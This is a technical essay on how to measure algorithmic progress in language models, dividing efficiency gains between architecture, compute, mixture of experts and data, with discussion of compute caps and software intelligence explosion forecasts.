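| Extra normalization | 0.019 | 10% |
| Attention gate | −0.002 | −1% |

If no more than two changes interact at once, these averages are also Shapley values for the fall in loss, and the shares can be calculated directly from them. Without that assumption, the design cannot separate certain effects, a problem known as aliasing. For example, the estimate for the attention gate includes any effect that arises only when the other four changes combine. Repeating the same 16 combinations reduces noise but does not remove this ambiguity.

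The main gains are mostly additive. The largest interaction is between Muon and the recurrent layers. Muon lowers the loss by 0.063 without those layers and by 0.038 with them, again ignoring three-way interactions. Testing components one at a time can mislead. The attention gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone, but had no effect on average across the combinations. The shares are of loss rather than compute, and the 48% partly reflects model size, because the mixture-of-experts models had about three times as many total parameters. Even so, the experiment shows that a modest number of small runs can measure interactions directly, in place of a proportional correction.

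### Retuning and the treatment of old methods

No experimental design measures a contribution fairly if the old method is poorly tuned. Researchers usually spend more effort tuning a method they are developing than the one they compare it with, which exaggerates the gain.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) ran an automatic search over settings for several recurrent networks. A standard LSTM with 10 million parameters reached a perplexity of 59.6 on the Penn Treebank, which is lower and therefore better than the published results for two newer designs, 65.4 with 24 million parameters and 62.4 with 54 million. Retuning improved one of the newer designs much less than the LSTM, probably because its inventors had already tuned it more. Melis and colleagues consider this extra tuning nearly unavoidable during development.

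The measured gain from a new optimizer also depends on how well the baseline is tuned. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model. Papers had claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW for many new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, none was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

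Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross as the learning rate falls near the end of training, so a comparison partway through may rank them wrongly. This is a concern for the gains Sanderson and colleagues report, because they compare a model partway through its training run with the basic model at the end of its run.

Gundlach and colleagues tuned their LSTM carefully. They started from the settings of Melis and colleagues and searched for the best learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight candidates at each of 11 sizes. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to stop it memorising a small dataset. In a test with a small LSTM, this lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If their fitted LSTM curve is extended to losses this high, the improvement is equivalent to roughly an eightfold increase in compute, about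 as much as the entire measured gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might still narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers or change how it grows with scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done little comparable work on LSTMs. The 1.67 figure for AdamW is uncertain for a similar reason. Other researchers have found a very small gap between SGD and Adam with the right settings, while Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD with batches of more than 128 sequences.

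More retuning does not always make a comparison fairer. An LSTM trained with settings that nobody knew in 2012 shows what the architecture could do, rather than what a developer could have done with it at the time. A researcher who wants to isolate the contribution of architecture should tune both models equally well. Explaining historical progress also requires training the LSTM with the settings of its period and crediting the difference between the two LSTM results to better training practice.

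## How the reference compute and reference algorithm change the answer

A gain measured on small models may be much larger or smaller on big ones. Gundlach and colleagues tuned their LSTM carefully to see how its disadvantage changes with training compute. They then extrapolated the trend to models far larger than any they trained, and most of their total for algorithmic progress comes from this extrapolation.

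### The LSTM and transformer curves

They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, on C4, a public collection of web text. Each run used 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual optimum. They then took the lowest loss that any model of each type had reached at each level of compute. Long runs do not distort this frontier, because a small model that trains past its best point simply falls behind a larger one. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 FLOP upward:

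| Model | Reducible loss | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2·C^(−0.093) | 0.999 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9·C^(−0.089) | 0.998 |
| LSTM | 39.7·C^(−0.067) | 0.980 |

A tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the modern transformer's reducible loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. The coefficient is the fitted loss at 1 FLOP, where no model exists, so the LSTM's having the smallest one is not an advantage. At 10^16 FLOP, the curves give the LSTM a reducible loss of 3.36 and the modern transformer 2.80. Extended to 10^22 FLOP, they give 1.33 and 0.78.

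The two transformers have nearly the same slope, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the innovations that separate them as scale-invariant, which is a reasonable approximation. If the small difference in slope is taken literally, the gain from those innovations would grow about 1.9-fold between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. Over the same range, the gain from moving from the LSTM to the modern transformer grows about 50-fold or 200-fold, depending on the direction of the comparison.

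### From two curves to a gain function

Suppose an LSTM trains with compute C. A modern transformer with compute C′ has the same loss when

86.2·C′^(−0.093) = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Taking base-10 logarithms and solving for C′ gives

log C′ = 0.72·log C + 3.62

The gain function f(C) is C/C′, the factor by which the transformer reduces the compute. Its logarithm is log C − log C′, so

log f(C) = 0.28·log C − 3.62

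The gain is about 7 at 10^16 FLOP and 340 at 10^22. If the two exponents were equal, the term with log C would vanish and the gain would be the same at every scale.

This is a backward gain. The forward gain comes from solving the same equation for the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C, and its logarithm is 0.388·log C − 5.03.

| Compute of the starting model (FLOP) | Backward gain (start from the LSTM) | Forward gain (start from the transformer) |
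|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 94 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,250 |

At 10^22 FLOP, the direction of the comparison alone changes the answer almost tenfold.

These figures are calculated from the published coefficients and do not appear in the paper. Rounding either exponent to three decimal places can change the backward gain at 10^22 FLOP by about 30% and the forward gain by about 50%. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 77 at the compute of leading models in 2017 and 352 at the compute of leading models in 2023, which is roughly 10^22 FLOP on the trend they use.

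The 352 and the 340 measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. The 352 is for an early transformer whose developer split compute between parameters and tokens as Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020. A better split multiplies the gain by 3.7, so an early transformer with that split would have a gain of about 1,300 over the LSTM. The Retro transformer's coefficients also give about 1,300 at 2023 compute if the comparison starts from the transformer, but only about 220 if it starts from the LSTM. The paper's headline numbers therefore appear to be forward gains, although its formal definition describes a backward gain.

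### The total of 3,360

Multiplying the gains gives a total of 3,360 by 2023. The LSTM-to-transformer step contributes a factor of 352 and the better split of compute a factor of 3.7. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from a twofold gain for mixture of experts and a gain of about 1.3 for the smaller changes to the transformer, after the correction for their interaction. Multiplying the backward gains in the same way would give a total of roughly 600.

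Multiplying the gains gives only an approximate total when they change with scale. A transformer that becomes 2.6 times as efficient performs as though it had 2.6 times the compute, and the LSTM is further behind at that level of compute. Allowing for this would raise the forward total from 3,360 to about 4,600.

The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' abstract gave 6,930 instead of 3,360, and their ICML 2026 listing still does. A modest revision to the experimental results halved this total, which is extrapolated beyond the measurements and depends heavily on the slopes. Scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700 in the first version and contribute about 1,300 now, while the other changes contribute about 2.6 in both. The measured gap between small LSTMs and transformers, however, rose from 6.28 to 7.9 at a loss of 5.3.

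Both totals are compatible with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000, whose uncertainty range extends down to a few hundred. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues suggested that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the remaining gap, which was then about threefold and is now about 6.5-fold.

The estimated gain is much smaller if compute stays at an earlier level. Forethought compares two figures based on the paper's first version. From 2017 to 2025, the efficiency gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold if compute follows the historical trend, but only 155-fold if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. The first figure implies that efficiency doubled about every 7 months, and the second about every 13. The 13-month doubling time would not apply at another fixed level of compute, and most of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to the transformer.

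The gain from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute with the one Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 also changes with scale, but it does not follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart. With 10^22 FLOP, the older rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, and the newer one gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute the older split wastes. Their formula gives a gain of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. The gain is smallest near the middle of this range because the two rules agree best there. The 3.7 in the total is the gain at the compute of leading models in 2023. No one trained pairs of models to measure it, so it depends entirely on the fitted law. A forum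 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes this change as the correction of a mistake in an otherwise well-tuned transformer. With a reference algorithm that did not contain the mistake, there would be no gain from correcting it.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Small changes in slope have large effects far from the data. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents of the LSTM and the transformer by 25% in each direction. This is equivalent to giving the LSTM an exponent of 0.0605 or 0.0735 instead of 0.067. The effect depends on which point of the curve stays fixed:

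| Fixed point | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss at 10^16 FLOP | 485 | 35,860 |
| Fitted coefficient (loss at 1 FLOP) | 17 | 2.16 million |

The first range is more informative because changing the exponent while keeping the coefficient fixed also changes the loss at scales where the researchers trained real models. With an exponent of 0.0735, for example, the LSTM's reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP would fall from 3.36 to about 2.65, below the transformer's 2.80, which contradicts the experiment.

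The 25% change is a scenario, not a confidence interval. The statistical error on the LSTM's exponent is only about 0.001, which would give a range of about 1,000 to 1,800 around the estimated gain of 1,300 for a well-proportioned early transformer. Changing the assumed irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 also has relatively little effect on the total. In every scenario, the switch from the LSTM and the better split of compute account for most of the progress. But these tests all assume that the power laws continue to hold and that the LSTM curve shows the best an LSTM can do.

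Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the compute of leading models in 2023. Estimating a forward gain requires extrapolating even further. If an LSTM needs 1,300 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, it needs more than 10^25 FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run in the experiment. The backward gain requires only the LSTM's loss at 10^22 FLOP and the compute a transformer needs to reach that loss, so it is the safer estimate, though still far outside the data.

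The models were also unusually small. The tokenizer has 50,257 possible tokens, and the largest LSTM stores 384 numbers for each. This table takes up about 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer, which is supposed to distinguish an LSTM from a transformer. In a large model the proportions would be very different, and the slope might be too.

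Kaplan and colleagues made this kind of error earlier. They measured a real trend, but it was misleading at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues note that later researchers traced the flaw in Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation partly to small models and partly to how they had counted the parameters in this table.

Tuning is another concern, since researchers have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues ran each learning-rate trial on only 5% of the optimal number of tokens, then used the results to predict the best rate for every model size. The best rate in a short run may not be the best in a full one. They also followed earlier practice and let the LSTM learn from connections only up to 32 tokens back, while the transformer could learn from its full sequence of 128. Learning from longer connections might help larger LSTMs more. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the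 one-layer version at every size they tested, but that does not rule out deeper designs for much larger models.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of acoustic models by Droppo and Elibol, which found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids in how loss falls with more data. Because the hybrids still contain a transformer, the second study is only indirect evidence about pure LSTMs.

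The gain's growth from about 8 to 29 within the tested range is well supported. A gain of hundreds or more is plausible at the scale of leading models, but the experiments don't show whether it would be 300 or 3,000. The most direct check would be to run LSTMs at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI reports that a lack of compute limited the project, whose final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

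### The same models against different baselines

If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Imagine a developer who finds the modern transformer with mixture of experts and then discovers nothing else. Each year the developer trains the same kind of model with 4.2 times as much compute as the year before, which is the historical growth rate for notable models.

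Gundlach and colleagues find that the developer's algorithmic efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. They assume that mixture of experts gives a twofold gain over the dense transformer at every scale, so the gain stays twofold from year to year. The growth rate itself changes with scale when the reference is a transformer with Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute.

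The gain over the LSTM grows with compute because the fitted curves have different slopes. The forward gain is proportional to C^0.388, so when compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the gain rises by about 75% a year (4.2^0.388 ≈ 1.75). The backward gain is proportional to C^0.28 and rises by 49% a year. The published 63% lies between the two. All three rates measure how fast the LSTM's disadvantage grows, although the developer abandoned the LSTM before the first year.

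A forecaster could easily misread such a trend. If compute stopped growing, the gain over the LSTM would stop growing too, even though the 63% rate had held steady for years. If compute kept growing, the measured gain would keep rising without helping anyone who already used transformers. This year's best method is the appropriate baseline for forecasting how much better next year's methods will be. An old baseline is suitable for explaining how the field moved away from it.

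The choice of LSTM also matters. Gundlach and colleagues used a standard version that would have been available in 2012 and left out variants developed after 2018. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested xLSTM, a recent recurrent architecture that can be trained in parallel. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At equal compute, xLSTM had a lower loss than a dense transformer across almost all of this range. With xLSTM as the reference, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain would be less than 1.

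Beck and colleagues trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens in their main comparison. Attention takes a lot of compute at such lengths, while the compute for xLSTM's recurrent layers grows only in proportion to the length, so an xLSTM can have more parameters than a transformer for the same training compute. Their result implies that not every recurrent network has the poor slope of the 2012 LSTM, so "the gain from replacing recurrence with attention" is a misleading description of the 352. The result does not imply that researchers should have kept the LSTM in 2017, because xLSTM uses later ideas and alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers as a transformer.

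Gains that grow with scale can also be small. *SMELT* (2026) compares two mixture-of-experts transformers, one of which passes each token through its middle layers twice. The models have closely matched parameter counts, operations per token and memory needs during use. Repeating the layers saves 14.7% of training compute at 10^21 FLOP, a gain of 1.17, and the fitted saving rises with scale from 6.8% to 18.0%. Like the gain from switching away from the LSTM, this gain depends on scale, but it is measured against a strong modern baseline and is well below a factor of two.

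### Does the mixture-of-experts gain grow with scale?

The 0% growth against dense transformers depends on the assumption that mixture of experts always gives a twofold gain. This architecture replaces a transformer's feed-forward layer with many networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can have far more parameters without a matching increase in operations per token.

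Gundlach and colleagues took their upper limit of 2 from a few published comparisons. One, on image models, found slightly less than a twofold saving. In another, a mixture-of-experts model did worse than a dense model that used twice the compute, which also implies a gain below 2. A third reported a threefold gain but did not compare both types of model at their best split of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is for a constant number of experts, and they acknowledge that the gains from newer designs may grow with scale.

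Clark and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models would shrink as models grew, and that dense models would overtake them at very large sizes. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, attribute this prediction to a fixed training length of 130 billion tokens. A very large model needs far more text than that, so the prediction was about badly undertrained models. Clark and colleagues also kept each expert as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced.

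Krajewski and colleagues changed both conditions. They ran more than 100 experiments, varying the amount of text and splitting the experts into smaller ones. Their fitted law gives a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40-fold above 10^25. The second figure is doubtful because the law predicts losses of about 1.5 at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and 1.37 at 5 × 10^25, well below the floors of 1.7 to 2.0 other researchers have estimated for web text. Floors vary with the text and the tokenizer, but the law's floor of 0.47 is so low that its predictions for very large models need separate confirmation.

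In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains that also rise with compute. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and tuned the batch size and learning rate separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. The gain depended mainly on training compute and on the fraction of experts active for each token. With about 3% of experts active, their formula gives a gain of roughly 4.5 at 10^20 FLOP and just over 7 at 10^22.

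Tian and colleagues then tested the second prediction with a larger pair of models. A mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute. This makes their estimate more convincing than a pure extrapolation. However, one pair of models cannot show how the gain changes with scale, and the dense model trained on far more tokens than was compute-optimal for its size. A smaller dense model trained on a different amount of text might have reached the same loss with less compute.

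The estimates of 2, 7 and 20 differ partly because they measure different designs. The twofold figure describes older designs with a constant number of experts, while the larger figures come from designs with many small experts and carefully chosen training lengths. Theory gives a reason to expect both kinds of result. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constants of a scaling law and not its exponents, which would make the gain flat. But in the large experiments, the gain from the newer designs appears to grow with scale, so a flat twofold gain now looks like a poor assumption for them.

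The lower figure is easier to defend for progress up to 2023, because the designs behind the higher ones appeared later. It is more questionable for 2025 and beyond. If the gain from mixture of experts at 10^22 FLOP were 7-fold instead of 2-fold, the total would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800, and mixture of experts would account for 21% of it on a logarithmic scale instead of 9%. The developer with no new discoveries would also appear to improve relative to dense transformers. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, with compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate would be about 16% a year instead of zero.

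All of these gains are measured in operations, which can make mixture of experts look better than it is in practice. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, report that their early training software ran more slowly as they added experts, even though the useful work per token hardly changed. The computers still had to store, move and update the extra parameters. If a model needs half as many operations but the hardware performs them at half the speed, it takes just as long to train. Tao and colleagues redesigned the software to reduce this slowdown, so the computer time a developer saves depends on engineering as well as on the architecture and the amount of compute.

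## Whether gains that grow with scale belong to architecture or to compute

On the fitted curves, replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7 to 15 at 10^16 FLOP, and by a factor of hundreds or thousands at 10^22 FLOP. The transformer is the same at both scales, so the extra saving appeared only because training runs grew. But larger runs would have achieved much less with an LSTM. Anyone dividing progress between architecture and compute therefore has to decide how to credit a gain that needed both.

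### A four-corner calculation

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models give a reducible loss for each combination of architecture and compute:

| | 10^16 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Modern transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

The division that follows is a new calculation that does not appear in their paper. They trained both kinds of model at around 10^16 FLOP, but the losses at 10^22 FLOP are extrapolated far beyond those experiments.

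Going from the small LSTM to the large transformer lowers the loss by about 2.6. The architecture accounts for about 0.56 of the fall, or 22%, whether it changes before or after compute grows. Compute accounts for the other 78%, and there is almost no interaction to divide between them.

The natural logarithm of the reducible loss falls by 1.47, and here the order matters a great deal:

| Order | Architecture | Compute |
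|---|---|---|
| Architecture first | 0.18 (12%) | 1.28 (88%) |
| Compute first | 0.54 (37%) | 0.93 (63%) |
| Shapley value | 0.36 (25%) | 1.11 (75%) |

Architecture accounts for at least 12% of the gain and compute for at least 63%, whichever change comes first. The remaining quarter comes from their interaction. Adding the changes one at a time credits that quarter entirely to the second change, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two.

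The interaction vanishes in plain loss because the transformer removes a larger percentage of the LSTM's reducible loss as compute grows, but that loss shrinks, and the two trends happen to cancel. The transformer removes 17% of 3.36 at 10^16 FLOP and 42% of 1.33 at 10^22, both about 0.56. If the effect is measured in the logarithm of reducible loss, it triples, because it then depends only on the percentage removed.

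The cancellation depends on the endpoints. In plain loss, the gap between the curves peaks at about 0.65 between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, then narrows to 0.39 at 10^26. If the larger run used 10^19 FLOP, the architecture would receive 30% of the credit when added first and 34% when added last, a positive interaction. With 10^26 FLOP, it would receive 19% and 13%, a negative interaction.

Effective compute gives the same shares as log loss. An analyst can convert all four models into equivalent LSTM compute or equivalent transformer compute. Either conversion leaves the architecture's share of 12% or 37% unchanged, because it only divides the log loss by a fixed exponent. The choice between them does, however, change the transformer's multiplier at 10^22 FLOP almost tenfold.

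The shares are also less sensitive to the slope than the multipliers are. The 25% change in slope moves Gundlach and colleagues' total gain between 485 and 35,860, but it moves the architecture's Shapley share only between 22% and 28%. The share depends much more on how far compute grows. If the larger run used 10^17 FLOP, just more than the largest LSTM in the experiment, the share would be 54%, because compute would have grown tenfold instead of a million-fold.

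All of these are shares of total progress, including the progress from larger runs, while the transformer's 72%, based on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, is a share of the efficiency gain alone.

### Competing claims to the interaction

Gundlach and colleagues lean towards attributing these gains to compute. They suggest that measured efficiency may have risen so steadily because the compute budgets of leading models grew steadily, more than because discoveries arrived at a regular rate. Measured in logarithms, about a third of the transformer's gain at 10^22 FLOP on their curves was already present at 10^16 FLOP, and the rest came with scale.

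*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate mostly reflects a one-time switch whose advantage kept growing with compute. But a commenter points out that Ho and colleagues' data include models of different sizes from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should in principle show no algorithmic progress. In practice, date and compute are so closely correlated in the data that their effects are hard to separate.

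There is also some direct evidence of progress without larger training runs. Epoch AI infers a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year from comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. Both are transformers with similar training compute, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor growth in compute can explain the difference, though better data might.

The opposite view credits the architecture with the part of the gain that grows with scale. A million-fold increase in compute removes 60% of an LSTM's reducible loss and 72% of a transformer's, so some of the improvement from the extra compute depended on the transformer. A commenter on the same post makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The problems that people wrote for it would have been useless without the training method, so it is hard to say whether the problems or the method contributed more.

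This argument supports giving the architecture 37%, its leave-one-out credit, but it applies equally to compute. Without the larger budget, the transformer would have lowered log loss by 0.18 instead of 0.54. The interaction would disappear if either the new architecture or the larger budget were removed, so neither has a better claim to all of it.

One compromise is to follow the historical order, in which the switch from LSTMs to transformers came partway through the growth in compute. On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, leading models in 2017 were trained with roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP. If compute grows to that level with LSTMs and the rest of the way with transformers, the architecture receives 22% of the credit. This is close to its Shapley value of 25%, which is what it would receive if the switch came at 10^19 FLOP, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The agreement depends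 on when the transformer was invented. Had it appeared in 2012, the same technology would have received less credit under the historical order.

Some commentators reject the division between architecture and compute. They argue that researchers find better methods by running many experiments, so compute contributes to algorithmic progress as well as allowing larger models. One example is the correction to the split between parameters and training tokens. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the correction probably took until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required an expensive series of large runs.

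Others reply that most experiments are small, and that researchers usually extrapolate from them before committing to a large run. Gundlach and colleagues' own work supports this, since they detected the transformer's steeper slope with LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP. But Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

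The four-corner calculation cannot settle this dispute because it assumes the transformer already exists. It divides the benefit of using an architecture and a compute budget together, but leaves out what it took to discover the architecture. The most informative way to divide that benefit is to report the interaction separately, with 12% from the architecture alone, 63% from compute alone, and about a quarter that required both.

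OpenAI's 2026 loss record lacks two of the four combinations of old and new methods and budgets. It doesn't include the loss of the old methods with the new budget, or of the new methods with the old budget. Even if gw is right that accumulated research and underused compute together caused the recent fall in loss, we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

### Progress with compute held fixed

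Another way to assess the role of compute is to estimate how much methods would have improved if training runs had never grown. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought estimates the gain over an LSTM from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did historically and 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP.

That is 14.4 doublings against 7.3, so about half of the doublings depended on larger training runs.

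Even the slower rate, one doubling every 13 months, overstates the steady flow of discoveries because it includes the switch to the transformer. Without that switch, Gundlach and colleagues' accounting leaves mainly the factor of 2.6 from mixture of experts and smaller changes, or one doubling in nearly six years. That estimate is probably too slow, since the accounting omits better data and newer mixture-of-experts designs.

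The figure of 155 is uncertain. The current curves, with the same twofold gain for mixture of experts, give a gain of about 50-fold or 180-fold at 10^18 FLOP, depending on the direction of the comparison. The first version of the paper gives a gain of only 20-fold at that scale, less than its 32-fold estimate for hardware improvement over a decade under Moore's law. All of these figures are far below 21,400, so the conclusion that small models gained much less still holds, but the 13-month doubling time is only a rough estimate.

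The counterfactual also assumes that researchers would have found the same methods in a world of small models. They might have missed some. For example, the old and new ways of splitting compute perform almost identically at 10^19 FLOP, so researchers would have had little reason to correct the old one. But they would also have worked harder on methods that suit small budgets, which real developers had little incentive to perfect. These effects push in opposite directions, and no experiment has measured either.

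### Caps on training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit the compute used in the largest training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Forethought discusses, recommends a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would steadily weaken the cap. It therefore also calls for restrictions on AI research, while acknowledging that these would normally be a bad idea.

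The table shows how much compute today's methods would need to match a 10^24 FLOP run after five years under the cap:

| Rate of progress at capped compute | Equivalent compute with today's methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Doubling every 13 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Doubling every six years | 1.8 × 10^24 |

If most efficiency gains need growing compute, algorithmic progress under a compute cap would be slower than the threefold rate. The cap would then stay effective for longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Forethought draws this conclusion, which is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' view that limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress.

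However, the two slower rates come from experiments on pretraining loss at scales far below 10^24 FLOP. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b concerns a capability, and its range includes the threefold assumption. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year before its February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A cap on training compute would not directly prevent improvements in data, but it would restrict distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, because the cap would also apply to the larger model.

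Josephson notes that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 under export controls that limited its access to advanced chips, using 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek still produced a strong model, but the most effective innovations it used work best at scale, so a developer with much less compute might have gained little from them.

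*AI 2040*, another proposal that Forethought discusses, would instead let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work if the important gains depend on scale, because even a poor implementation of such a method has a large advantage in larger runs, which makes the method easier to notice. In its example, a badly built transformer in 2026 might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would still see at once that it was better.

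A method discovered later may also have a larger immediate effect. If a method triples efficiency at today's scale and multiplies it by 100 at a future, larger scale, delaying its discovery replaces a gradual gain with a sudden jump. A cap that governments later lift carries the same risk, since developers could then apply several years of accumulated methods to much larger runs.

### Automated research at fixed compute

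A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research, improve their own software, and so do research still faster without more hardware. Epoch AI explains that models of this process depend on the returns to research effort, usually written r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. The loop accelerates progress if r is above 1 and fades out if r is below 1.

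Crediting scale-dependent gains to research raises the estimate of r. Suppose cumulative research effort doubled 10 times while efficiency doubled 14 times, which gives an r of 1.4. If half of the efficiency doublings came from larger training runs, research alone produced seven, and r is 0.7. An Epoch AI author knows of no existing model of the intelligence explosion that counts growth in training compute as a source of software progress, so these models may overstate r.

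Another correction would raise r. Several estimates of r assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, but Epoch AI's best guess is now tenfold, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. In logarithms, a tenfold annual gain is about twice a threefold one, so it would roughly double r and cancel the halving in the example. The two corrections come from different measures of progress, so the cancellation is only suggestive. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear but now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before. He puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15%.

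Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the size of the correction also depends on how often researchers reset the baseline. Davidson agrees that scale-dependent algorithms make an explosion less likely, but expects the effect to be small because AI companies probably measure progress every few months. In an invented example, mixture of experts cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. A company that adopts it at 10^20 and then compares each new method with the previous one records the 1.1 but not the later growth to 4, so its measured rate of progress is close to the rate at fixed compute.

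This is a good reason not to apply Forethought's halving to every estimate. The halving suits a comparison with an LSTM over eight years in which compute grew enormously, but not a series of comparisons between recent models. However, Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

Forethought argues that scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely, because each level of compute may make new methods worthwhile. An explosion that began with training runs of 10^32 FLOP might draw on many methods that do nothing useful at 10^27. This would weaken the opposing argument, which is that past progress at fixed compute was slower than it seemed and so future progress should be slower too. If new methods become useful at each level, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find with much more compute.

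Holding compute fixed at a high level differs from holding it at 10^18 FLOP, because automated researchers with a large budget could get the full benefit of a scale-dependent method as soon as they found it. Their gains would depend on how many such methods human researchers had left undiscovered at that scale. That number could be large if compute had recently grown faster than people could explore it, or small if they had already found the best ideas.

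The two arguments are not equally well supported. Experiments show at least one large gain that grew with compute, but the claim that many undiscovered methods exist at higher scales is speculation. Scale dependence is therefore a modest reason to expect slower progress at fixed compute, and a stronger reason to distrust any forecast that extrapolates the historical rate. Such forecasts are weakest where progress comes from outside pretraining. Reinforcement learning, for instance, needs a model that already succeeds often enough to have successes to reinforce, which suggests but does not prove that its gains depend on scale.

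## Separating better data from better model recipes

The experiments on LSTMs and transformers don't measure the effect of changing the data, because Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same text. But between 2019 and 2025, developers changed their training text as thoroughly as they changed their models. To measure how much each change contributed, researchers have to vary the data and the models separately and find a fair way to compare models trained on different text.

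### Why data is hard to isolate

Losses are hard to compare when models train on different text. If one model trains on encyclopedia articles and another on forum posts, and each is tested on new text of the same kind, their losses differ partly because one kind of text is easier to predict. Testing both on the same passages removes this problem, as OpenAI did for the 13 models whose losses Cotra and Denain analysed. But a model also does better on text that resembles its training data, so a test on encyclopedia articles would favour the first model.

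Benchmarks are similarly biased towards training text that resembles exam questions. Benchmark scores and loss can also give different results. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues in which selecting text with a quality classifier improved benchmark scores but not necessarily the loss on high-quality text.

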